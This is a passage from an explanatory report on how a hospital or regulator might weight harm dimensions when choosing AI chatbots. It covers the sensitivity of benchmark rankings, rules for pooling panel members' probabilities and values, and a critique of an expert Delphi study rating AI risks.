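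The table shows the leader under each profile and how far GPT-5 mini, the leader under equal weights, fell behind it.

| Profile | Main emphasis | Leader | GPT-5 mini's deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | None | GPT-5 mini, 81.8 | 0 |
| Healthcare | False information, privacy, safety | Claude Haiku 4.5, 81.6 | 0.4 |
| Code assistant | Secure code, resistance to manipulated prompts and jailbreaks | GPT-5 mini, 82.2 | 0 |
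| Customer chatbot | Fairness, few needless refusals, unfamiliar wording | Gemini 3 Flash, 83.5 | 1.4 |
| Content moderator | Safety, jailbreaks, few needless refusals | GPT-5 mini, 86.0 | 0 |
| Research | Privacy, fairness, factual accuracy | GPT-4o, 80.3 | 2.4 |

Four different models led under the six profiles. Switching profiles reversed the order of 27 percent of model pairs on average. Deniz and colleagues also report this as a Kendall's tau of 0.455, which is the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse. GPT-4o moved the most, from first place for research to 14th for code assistants. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 never moved more than two places.

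Deniz and colleagues created the profiles themselves rather than eliciting weights from hospitals, programmers or anyone else. They call the profiles one reasonable interpretation of regulatory and other guidelines. The more extreme the profiles, the more pairs they would have reversed.

They therefore also drew 10,000 weightings from a flat Dirichlet distribution over the nine dimensions. Eight models came first at least once, but the four with the best average scores accounted for 82 percent of the first places. On average, only 67 percent of the original top five stayed in the top five under a random weighting. The average tau between the random-weight rankings and the equal-weight ranking was 0.775. This is not directly comparable with the 0.455, because it covers all the models, including many weak ones that lose under almost any weights, while the lower figure covers only 15 strong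 ones.

The flat distribution has the same problem here as in the hospital. Deniz and colleagues sort their nine dimensions into three groups: safety and reliability (four dimensions), security and robustness (three), and privacy and fairness (two). Random weightings therefore give privacy and fairness a combined average weight of only 0.22. If the researchers had drawn weights for the three groups first, that average would have been 0.33, and GPT-4o, which had the best privacy score, would probably have won more often.

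Equal weights don't give the dimensions equal influence. Among the top 15 models, scores for resisting jailbreaks ranged from 51.4 to 99.5, while scores for safety in ordinary use ranged only from 85.4 to 99.3. With the same weight on both, jailbreak resistance has much more effect on the ranking.

Counting reversed pairs can also make small changes look serious. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) describes six job candidates whose exact order holds for only a narrow set of weights. Just outside that set, the only changes are a swap between the third and fourth candidates or between the last two, which wouldn't matter to an employer with one job to fill. Chen and Jagadish therefore let users decide which changes count, and a user who cares only about the winner can measure the share of weightings that keep the same winner. In the aiXamine results the winner does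 change, but someone who chose GPT-5 mini for every use would never be more than 2.4 points behind the leader, while someone who chose GPT-4o would be 9.1 points behind as a code assistant.

### When better weights are worth paying for

The hospital can buy a chatbot now or hold another workshop to refine its weights. The *value of information* is how much better its choice would be, on average, if it learned more before choosing.

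Suppose the hospital believes that, after a thorough process, its panel would settle on either the clinicians' weights or the security staff's weights from the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the hospital has to choose now, averaging each model's scores under the two sets of weights favors Model A:

Model A: 0.7·80.5 + 0.3·71 = 77.65

Model B: 0.7·72 + 0.3·81 = 74.7

If it could learn the right weights first, it would pick the better model in either case and expect

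0.7·80.5 + 0.3·81 = 80.65

So perfect knowledge of the weights is worth 3 points. If the hospital would pay $10,000 for each extra point, it should spend at most $30,000 on learning them.

Real workshops are less reliable than that. If the workshop identifies the right weights 80 percent of the time, its value drops to about 1.2 points, because the hospital will sometimes switch to Model B when it should have kept Model A. If it is right only 65 percent of the time, it is worth nothing, because Model A would still be the better choice even if the result favored the security staff's weights, so the hospital would buy Model A either way.

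The same calculation works with a Dirichlet distribution. The computer draws many weightings, calculates how many points the hospital would lose under each by buying the model with the best average score, and averages the losses. For the nurse's means, perfect knowledge of the weights is worth 1.9 points with A = 10 and 0.7 points with A = 40. This average loss is more useful than the percentage of draws in which Model B wins (38 or 31 percent) because it also accounts for the size of each loss.

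By this measure, the choice of weights matters less in the aiXamine results than the 27 percent of reversed pairs suggests. A buyer who thought the six profiles equally likely should choose GPT-5 mini, and would lose an average of 0.7 points by not knowing which profile was right. Measurement error could plausibly produce gaps of about that size between the leading models, so improving the tests might help the buyer more than refining the weights.

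However, the average can hide a low score that matters more than the weights. GPT-5 mini scored 69.4 on privacy, compared with 91.1 for GPT-4o. A hospital that required at least 75 on privacy would reject GPT-5 mini under all six profiles, so its panel might achieve more by agreeing on that minimum than by refining the weights.

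## Combining the weights of people who disagree

A Dirichlet distribution can describe one nurse who is unsure of her weights. But the twelve members of the hospital's panel may each be sure of weights that conflict. *Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities or weightings into one by a stated rule. Most of the rules come from research on probabilities, where it is easiest to see what each rule does. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews this research.

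### Three rules for pooling probabilities

Linear pooling is the ordinary average. If k1 to kn are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and state how much influence each member has, the pooled probability of an event is

P = k1·P1 + k2·P2 + ... + kn·Pn

Logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, multiplies instead of adding. For each possible outcome the organizers calculate

P1^k1 · P2^k2 · ... · Pn^kn

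and then rescale the results to sum to 1.

*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews what each rule preserves. Under linear pooling, the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the group adopts any opinion that all members share. With three or more possible outcomes, no other rule has both properties. The first property makes manipulation harder, since nobody can shift the pooled probability of a leak by adding a question about something else.

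With linear pooling, the answer can depend on whether a group averages its opinions before or after seeing new evidence. Suppose a hospital's nurse sees a 20 percent chance that Model A has a certain security flaw, and its security officer sees an 80 percent chance. A test then comes back positive, as it does for 80 percent of models with the flaw and 20 percent of models without it. By Bayes' rule, the nurse moves to 50 percent and the officer to 94 percent, and their average is 72 percent. If the hospital averages their opinions before the test, it starts at 50 percent and the positive test raises that to 80 percent. Whoever decides when to release the test result therefore has some control over the hospital's conclusion. Logarithmic pooling gives 80 percent in either order, and this independence from order is called external Bayesianity.

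Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, doubt that linear pooling's failure here is serious. The officer gave a positive result a probability of 0.68 and the nurse gave it 0.32, so the officer predicted better and arguably deserves more weight afterwards. If their weights then change from equal to 0.68 and 0.32, linear pooling also gives 80 percent whether they pool before or after updating on the result.

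Under logarithmic pooling, the probability of one outcome can depend on how the organizers divide up the other outcomes. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give a 50 percent chance of no rain, but one thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain and the other thinks the reverse. The pooled chance of no rain stays at 50 percent if the organizers pool over just rain and no rain, but rises to between 51 and 52 percent if they pool over heavy rain, light rain and no rain.

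Even unanimity isn't always worth preserving. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who drew white assumes the other person probably drew black, and answers "odd". If both answer "odd", each has reasoned correctly, but the observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two, which is even.

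The example works only because each person has evidence the other lacks. If they heard each other's answers, both would switch to "even". The hospital therefore has a good reason to let its members talk before it pools their estimates. For people who hold separate evidence and can't talk, Dietrich and List suggest multiplying probabilities without averaging them. If several experts start from a much lower prior and each reach 90 percent on independent evidence, the group should end up above 90 percent.

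The third rule averages quantiles, the values that people state for fixed percentages. Suppose the nurse's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the number of leaks are 2, 10 and 18, and the officer's are 42, 50 and 58. Averaging these gives 22, 30 and 38. If both people's uncertainty follows a bell curve, linear pooling instead gives a distribution with two humps and a 90 percent range of about 4 to 56. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) prove in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that the two methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles always gives a sharper distribution.

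Averaging quantiles produces a range as wide as a typical member's but discards the disagreement between members. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, points out that the resulting uncertainty doesn't depend on how far apart the experts are. If the officer had said 442, 450 and 458, the averaged range would still be only 16 leaks wide.

The evidence on accuracy is divided. Cooke applied both rules to the same 49 expert panels used to test performance weights. The quantile average failed the calibration test at the 5 percent level in 28 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool in 2. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that the quantile average did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. This may be because economic forecasters disagree less, so averaging quantiles discards less. Even without the lawyer who misread the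 question, the hospital panel's first answers ranged from 4 to 60 leaks, so linear pooling looks safer.

### Pooling overconfident people

Linear pooling can turn overconfident answers into a reasonably calibrated pool. The reason is an identity that Cooke derives for equal influence:

variance of the pool = average of the members' variances + variance of their means

Suppose each member's best guess is typically off by 10 leaks, but each claims to be off by only 5 (both figures are standard deviations). If the members' errors are independent, their best guesses scatter with a standard deviation of 10. In a large panel, the pool's standard deviation is √(5² + 10²), or about 11. The errors mostly cancel out in the average, so the pool's spread is, if anything, too wide.

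If all members make the same error, their guesses coincide. The pool's stated error is then 5, but its actual error is 10, the same as each member's. Most panels probably fall somewhere in between. With a shared error of 8 and individual errors of 6, each member is still off by 10, because 8² + 6² = 10². The pool's stated error is then √(5² + 6²), or 7.8, which is close to its actual error of about 8.

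Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that linear pooling tends to widen distributions, and think this helps explain why it works well on forecasts that are too narrow. The widening hurts when the individual forecasts are already calibrated. They cite a proof by Hora that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

The correction depends on members still disagreeing when the hospital pools their answers. If members of a Delphi panel move toward the median without learning anything new, the second term of the formula shrinks and the pooled answer becomes overconfident again.

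### Averaging weightings

The same arithmetic works for weightings. Suppose a clinician and a security officer agree about bias and toxicity but not about what matters most.

| | Robustness | Privacy | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Security officer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Geometric average | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

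The geometric average takes the square root of the product of the two people's weights, which is 0.26 for 0.7·0.1 and 0.10 for 0.1·0.1. The four roots add up to 0.73, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. Bias and toxicity each rise to 0.14, although both people gave them 0.10, because the geometric average shrinks the weights of the dimensions on which people disagree.

Geometric averaging also lets any member veto a harm by giving it zero weight. If eleven members give toxicity a weight of 0.3 and one gives it zero, the arithmetic average is 0.275, but the geometric average is zero because it multiplies the weights together. A very small weight has a similar but milder effect. If the twelfth member writes 0.001 and everyone divides their remaining weight equally, the geometric average is about 0.21. Dietrich and List therefore restrict geometric pooling to people who rule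 nothing out. If the clinician put all the weight on robustness and the officer put all of it on privacy, every geometric average would be zero and the rule would give no answer.

Geometric averaging has the advantage of giving the same result whether weights are adjusted for new facts before or after averaging. If leaks turn out to be three times as common as everyone thought, each member should triple the privacy weight and rescale. With arithmetic averaging, the clinician and the officer get a pooled privacy weight of 0.56 if they adjust their own weights first, and 0.67 if the hospital adjusts the average. With geometric averaging, it is 0.63 either way.

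For choosing between models, though, geometric averaging has a worse flaw, because it can favor a model that every member scores lower. Suppose two members both give privacy 0.3 and toxicity 0.05. One gives robustness 0.6 and bias 0.05, and the other swaps those two weights. With the hospital's test scores, Model A scores higher under both members' weights, by 1.25 and 4 points. Geometric averaging raises the privacy weight to 0.43, and Model B wins by almost 4 points. Arithmetic averaging can't do this, because a model's score under the average weights is the average of its scores under the members' weights. A hospital that pools finished weights should therefore use the arithmetic average.

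### Keeping two camps visible

Under the arithmetic average, Model B wins by 3.5 points. The average does not show that the clinician's weights favor Model A by 10 points while the officer's favor Model B by 17.

A mixture preserves this information. Suppose half the panel shares the clinician's view and half shares the officer's, and a Dirichlet distribution with a total of 40 describes the uncertainty within each camp. To draw a weighting from the mixture, a computer picks a camp at random and then draws from that camp's distribution. This is linear pooling applied to distributions over weightings. Model A wins under almost every weighting from the clinicians' camp and almost none from the officers', so it wins in about 50 percent of draws.

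If the hospital instead describes the whole panel with one Dirichlet distribution, with the average weights as its means and the same total of 40, model A wins only about 15 percent of the time. This distribution gives an 80 percent chance that the weight on robustness is between 0.3 and 0.5, although nobody on the panel holds that view and the mixture gives that range less than 1 percent. Logarithmic pooling of the two camps' distributions produces this same distribution, because it averages their parameters.

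The mixture doesn't settle which model the hospital should buy, since its average weights still favor Model B by 3.5 points. But it shows that the panel is split between two firm, opposing views rather than hesitant, so asking everyone to reflect longer will probably not help, while looking for a third model that both camps could accept might.

Elkin and Pettigrew also consider treating the whole set of opinions as the group's view instead of merging them. This meets every condition on their list, which no averaging rule does. But the group then can't discount anyone, so one member with an extreme and unfounded opinion can stretch the group's range to run from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

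### Pooling facts and values separately

The hospital could also pool *r*, the expected number of harmful events, separately from *v*, the badness of each one, and then multiply the two results. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, study a similar approach to probabilities, in which a group first settles its basic judgments, which then constrain the rest. This approach is useful for weights because people's influence on *r* can depend on what they know, including how they scored on seed questions, without affecting their influence on *v*.

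But the result can contradict every member's view. Suppose a nurse and a lawyer both measure how bad each harm is in the same unit, such as the badness of one toxic reply.

| | Leaks | Biased decisions | Badness of a leak | Badness of a biased decision | Privacy total | Bias total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4.2 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Lawyer | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1.3 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.75 | 15 | 13.75 |

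The totals in the last row come from multiplying the averages. The nurse and the lawyer both rank bias above privacy, yet privacy ranks first in the pooled figures.

No averaging rule solves this in general. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied groups that derive their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option when everyone would prefer another. They proved that a group can meet all these conditions only by taking its beliefs from a single member. Mongin (1995) proved a related theorem in which the group has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's values, and a stricter unanimity condition leaves no solution.

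The nurse and the lawyer agree for opposite reasons. She thinks biased decisions are rare but terrible, while he thinks they are common but fairly mild. If both learned that there would be 5 leaks and 5 biased decisions, she would give bias a weight of 0.81 and he would give it 0.21. Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives a decision maker no reason to adopt their shared view.

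Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and calling it off at 0, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. They can't both be right about their chances, and if the odds were even, each would have an expected value of −2 from fighting.

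### Ways out of the conflict

The hospital could average each person's final weights. That would keep bias ranked first, at 0.51 to 0.49, and would respect every unanimous preference between models, including those that rest on contradictory beliefs. But the hospital could not properly correct the weights once it learned the actual number of leaks.

Gilboa and colleagues would instead weaken the unanimity condition, requiring the group to follow its members only in choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities and values are both linear combinations of the members'. On this view, the hospital can put privacy first and tell the nurse and the lawyer that they agreed only because they disagreed about the facts. Mongin's urn is still a problem for linear pooling of the probabilities, but less of one if the members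 have already shared what they know.

*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) also requires the group to learn from evidence as a rational individual would. Given weak conditions on unanimity and continuity, the only rules that meet this requirement average values linearly and beliefs geometrically (logarithmic pooling). If the numbers of leaks and biased decisions follow Poisson distributions, logarithmic pooling gives an expected 4 of each, and privacy still ranks first, by 12 to 11.

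Taking the geometric average of the badness as well would put bias back in first place, by 9.3 to 8.9. But that is the same as taking the geometric average of the finished weights, which can lead to choosing Model B when everyone prefers Model A.

Using ranges of probabilities does not remove the difficulty either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that a variant of the unanimity condition can conflict with respecting people's values even when everyone holds the same set of probabilities.

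Mongin describes another response, from what economists call the ex post school. Its members use people's values to decide how good each outcome would be, and then apply the decision maker's own probabilities, whatever the public believes. They say little about where those probabilities should come from. A hospital can fill this gap by asking experts about *r*, scoring them and pooling their answers.

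A panel can also choose not to average its members' values at all. The members would state how bad they think each harm is, and a body that has to answer for the decision would set the official values in public. For a hospital this could be the board, and for a regulator it could be a minister or a legislature. The factual estimates would still be open to checking, everyone would know who is responsible for the values, and nobody would have to pretend that anyone holds the average of a nurse's and a lawyer's values.

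The drawback is that one body's values override all others, which is a form of the dictatorship in Mongin's theorem. A board may also fear lawsuits more than harm to patients. Publishing the panel members' individual values next to the official ones would at least let patients see whose views the board overrode and whether different values would have changed the purchase.

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone agrees on the facts. In his example, everyone knows that a bridge to a richer country will end a traditional way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants the traditional way of life to end and puts up with the help to the poor, while another wants to help the poor and puts up with the loss of tradition, so both support the bridge. It is harder to see why a hospital should ignore an agreement like that, since no one could come to regret it after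 a later count of leaks, as the nurse or the lawyer might.

### Whose values count, and how much

A hospital that chooses to average people's values has to decide how much influence each person gets. Under the weights from earlier, clinicians prefer Model A by 8.5 points and security staff prefer Model B by 10. Suppose patients prefer Model A by 1.5 points and lawyers prefer Model B by 5.

| Rule | Clinicians | Patients | Security staff | Lawyers | Winner |
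|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 members counts equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Model A by 0.8 |
| Each of the 4 groups counts equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Model B by 1.25 |
| Each group counts equally, with doctors and nurses as separate groups | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | Model A by 0.7 |

All three rules sound fair, and each person's weights are the same under all of them. Under the first rule, whoever sent the invitations decided the outcome by inviting four clinicians and two lawyers. Under the other two, the outcome depends on which groups are listed, much as the weights depend on which harm dimensions are listed. The hospital should therefore commit to a rule before it sees anyone's answers.

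The theorems don't help with this choice. Gilboa and colleagues' result doesn't specify how much influence each person should have. Even a rule that gives one person all the influence satisfies it, although Gilboa and colleagues add that a majority should not disregard a minority's opinions and desires. Dietrich and List say that more competent people should have more influence if the goal is to get close to the truth, but that equal influence may be better if the goal is to represent the members fairly. Estimates of *r* fall under the first goal and judgments of *v* under the second.

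Fairness might still justify unequal influence. Patients bear most of the harm from all four dimensions, which is a good argument for giving them more than a third of the weight. But patients are a broad group, and averaging their answers can hide those of the minorities who suffer most from bias. The hospital could recruit extra members from those minorities or rely on a minimum score for bias.

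The unit of badness is a less visible source of influence. Doubling all of one member's numbers leaves that member's own weights unchanged but gives them twice the pull on the average. The nurse's two badness figures add up to 5.2 and the lawyer's to 6.3, so he had slightly more influence than she did. If the hospital rescales both pairs to sum to 1, the averages are 0.49 for a leak and 0.51 for a biased decision, and bias comes first after all. (With other figures, the reversal survives the rescaling.)

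Measuring every harm against one toxic reply doesn't fully solve this either, because the nurse may find a toxic reply much worse than the lawyer does, and no question on the form can establish that. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same total assumes that everyone cares equally about the harms taken together. That is probably the easiest assumption to defend to the panel, but it is a decision about whose values count, and the hospital should record it as one.

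## What panels on AI risk have produced

Most surveys about AI risk ask about AI as a whole, which doesn't help anyone weigh privacy risks against bias. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead used a Delphi panel of 272 experts from 37 countries to compare the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The panel held rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

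For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, defined each level for ten areas of harm. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. The table shows five of these areas.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Privacy | Unequal treatment | Toxic content |
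|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Contained breach of basic data | Noticeable bias at most | Moderately offensive at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people identifiable | Clear to systemic discrimination | Hate speech or harmful falsehoods reaching thousands |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Harassment or incitement affecting thousands |
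| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Apartheid-like conditions | Mass radicalization |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance or global loss of privacy | Systemic oppression worldwide | Breakdown of society or of shared truth |

The experts did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description vague because a figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored the experts' answers. They acknowledge that experts may therefore have had different policies in mind.

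### Eighteen risks at 10 percent or more

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10 percent by 2030. These were the five with the highest mean severity on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% confidence interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
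| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" refers to AI systems acquiring abilities such as deception or weapons design, regardless of who or what then causes the harm. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing one another and releasing unsafe systems. Environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10 percent with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5 percent.

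The intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the averages are from the truth. The intervals overlap so much that the order within the top five means very little.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact, so adding the percentages would not give the overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one doing so would be 85 percent. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than that of the largest, about 21 percent. The panel did not estimate where between these figures the overall chance lies.

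### The hospital's four harm dimensions

None of the hospital's four harm dimensions ranked in the top five, so each had a mean severity of at most 3.44. The panel still gave each at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, even with mitigations. These ratings came from 100 specialists for discrimination, 89 for unequal performance across groups, 106 for privacy, 58 for toxic content and 127 for lack of capability or robustness.

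The severity scale has no separate column for robustness, so experts who rated robustness, like the hospital's panel, had to imagine what injury an unreliable system would cause.

Experts explained their reasoning about the other dimensions in written comments. One expert on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm and 30 on severe harm, because companies are quickly adopting biased systems for hiring, credit and health care. An expert on toxic content thought a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely and would need something like a wider collapse of institutions, but still gave it a small probability.

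An expert on unequal performance asked what the harm should be compared with. Some versions of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function give overestimates for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and are more likely to die waiting. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance won't cover, it isn't obvious how many of the deaths to attribute to the formula. A hospital has the same problem if its chatbot gives some patients worse advice than others, but still helps them more than the alternative, a phone line that nobody answers.

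In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they barely changed, AI might only have become associated with the risks, without increasing them, because people now use it in almost everything. The experts were asked about harm "from" each AI risk, so each expert had to decide how much of a cyberattack or an election scandal to attribute to AI.

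The hospital can't use any of these ratings as weights for its chatbot. They describe harm to the whole world from all AI systems, while the hospital's privacy scale runs only from no leaks to 20 per 1,000 attempts and doesn't extend to outcomes like a total surveillance state. The study is more useful to a regulator, who would still need to take some care in turning its results into weights.

### From severity ratings to weights

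MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the mean severity is an average of the level numbers, weighted by the experts' points. A risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic gets

0.20·1 + 0.30·2 + 0.30·3 + 0.15·4 + 0.05·5 = 2.55

Averaging the level numbers treats every step up the scale as equally large, but the losses grow much faster than the numbers do. The discrimination expert who put 70 points on substantial and 30 on severe had a mean of 3.3 and gave catastrophe no chance. Someone who put 40 points on minor, 25 on substantial and 35 on catastrophic would have the same mean but expect far more harm.

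The weights given to these risks therefore depend heavily on the choice of summary. If a regulator divided each of the top five mean severities by their total, each risk would get a weight of 0.20. If it used the chances of catastrophe instead, dangerous capabilities would get 0.24 and false information 0.14. Using expected financial loss would give weights similar to those based on the chances of catastrophe, because losses of $100 billion or more far outweigh smaller ones. The panel didn't choose between these methods, and each implies a different view of how much worse a catastrophe is than a merely severe harm.

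The scale also contains value judgments. It puts a million deaths at the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some anchors don't match, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think settling such questions would take a separate Delphi study. In the earlier formula for weights, the experts supplied the probabilities, but the researchers who wrote the scale supplied most of the badness.

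### Whether the probabilities are calibrated

Nobody can check the forecasts until 2030, and the study had no seed questions, so we don't know how accurate these experts are. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that they chose specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Some seed questions were easy to find, such as how many incidents of each kind the AI Incident Database would add during the three months of the study.

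Experts also disagreed strongly about catastrophes, which the averages don't show. For dangerous capabilities, 120 experts gave an average estimate of 21.5 percent with a confidence interval about 9.5 points wide, which implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of around 27 points. Since no answer can be below zero, a spread this wide means that some answers were very high, and the typical expert probably answered below the average. In an extreme case, 80 percent of experts could answer 5 percent and the rest 87.5 percent, and the average would be the same. A regulator should ask for the median and the spread before treating 21.5 percent as the view of the field.

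#### Different experts for different risks

Apart from one question about overall concern, experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. This keeps out uninformed answers, but a different group rated each risk. Environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163. If people who study environmental harm use the word "catastrophic" more readily than people who study transparency, environmental harm will rank higher even if the two groups would agree about both risks after discussing them.

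People may also specialize in a risk because it worries them. Saeri and colleagues mention this, and add that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more concerned than those who don't. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey. Other respondents came through a public form or professional networks.

"Expertise" was also a fairly generous category, and the average panelist claimed it in more than eight of the 24 risks. One advantage is that many people rated several risks, so anyone can use the data Saeri and colleagues have published to check whether the ranking holds when the same people compare the same risks.

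#### Answers already filled in

In the second and third rounds, the questionnaire was pre-filled with each expert's own earlier answers to save time. For each risk, experts gave points to five levels in two scenarios, then rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor and 14 industries and the responsibility of the same seven kinds of actor. That comes to 38 numbers per risk, so an expert with eight risks could have to enter about 300.

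An expert who did nothing in the second round looks the same in the data as one who reconsidered and kept the same answer, so stable answers are weak evidence that the experts had made up their minds. People also anchor on their earlier answers even when a questionnaire doesn't pre-fill them. Asking each expert to re-enter a few randomly chosen answers from scratch would have taken little time and shown how much the pre-filled boxes affected their answers.

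#### A threshold that moved

Saeri and colleagues originally set the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss at $10 billion. When six experts tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud, the researchers learned that some AI-related damage, such as the cost of cybercrime, might already exceed that amount every year, so they raised the limit to $100 billion. This was sensible, since a forecast of a catastrophe that has already happened would be useless. But they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no level to put it in.

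A tenfold change in the definition could easily change which risks pass 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that even small changes could do so, and call the 10 percent line a reference level for comparing risks. This is in tension with their argument that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Those frameworks set limits for events they define, such as the failure of a dam, and the same percentage means something different if the threshold for what counts as the event is lower or higher.

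It is also unclear whether the loss has to come from one event or can build up over five years. One expert on discrimination doubted that pragmatic measures could keep its cost under $20 billion a year. That annual figure falls in the gap between severe and catastrophic, but over five years it comes to $100 billion, which is catastrophic. The experts probably used both readings. The chances of catastrophe for some risks would look surprisingly low if everyone had added up the losses, and high if everyone had pictured a single disaster.

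#### Agreement at the ends of the scale

The panel agreed more readily about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. It rated AI users and affected members of the public most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. Agreement was concentrated at the extremes of the scale. Ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the study's test for consensus 81 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

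Part of this difference comes from the test, which requires 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly at the median. (The threshold for that majority is more than 60 percent in the main article and more than 50 percent in the supplement.) If the median is 5 on a scale that ends at 5, at least half the answers must be 5. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half the answers are 3, so the test is harder to pass in the middle of the scale.

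Saeri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of remaining disagreement among the experts. One is about who is vulnerable, which is largely a factual question that better evidence could settle. The other is about whether companies that supply computing power should be held responsible for what others do with it. That depends on how people think about blame, so more evidence may not bring the experts closer to agreement.

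### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

All 272 experts also chose up to three risks that most concerned them, regardless of their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralization with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Random picks would have given each risk about 12.5 percent, so experts chose even the top risk only about twice as often as chance would predict.

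Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own fields may stand out more to them, or that the experts care about something the severity scale doesn't measure. The second explanation is plausible because none of the ten areas of harm is psychological. An expert worried about lonely people growing attached to a chatbot would have to rate the severity by the resulting deaths, losses or rights violations, and might find few.

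AI welfare had a clearer version of this problem. No area of harm covered it, so Saeri and colleagues told experts to adapt the human rights column, which many found hard. The researchers left these ratings out of their main charts and warn against reading them as a judgment that AI welfare is unimportant. The same warning should apply, at least partly, to the ratings for overreliance.

When experts pick three risks, splitting a category into separate items can push each part down the ranking, whereas splitting tends to raise the category's total when people assign weights. Disinformation campaigns and the loss of a shared reality are separate items on the list; 22.1 percent of experts chose the first and 21.6 percent the second. A single item covering both would have got between 22.1 and 43.7 percent, depending on how many experts chose both, and might well have come first. A regulator using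 the top-three list to set priorities would therefore want to know which items are closely related.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

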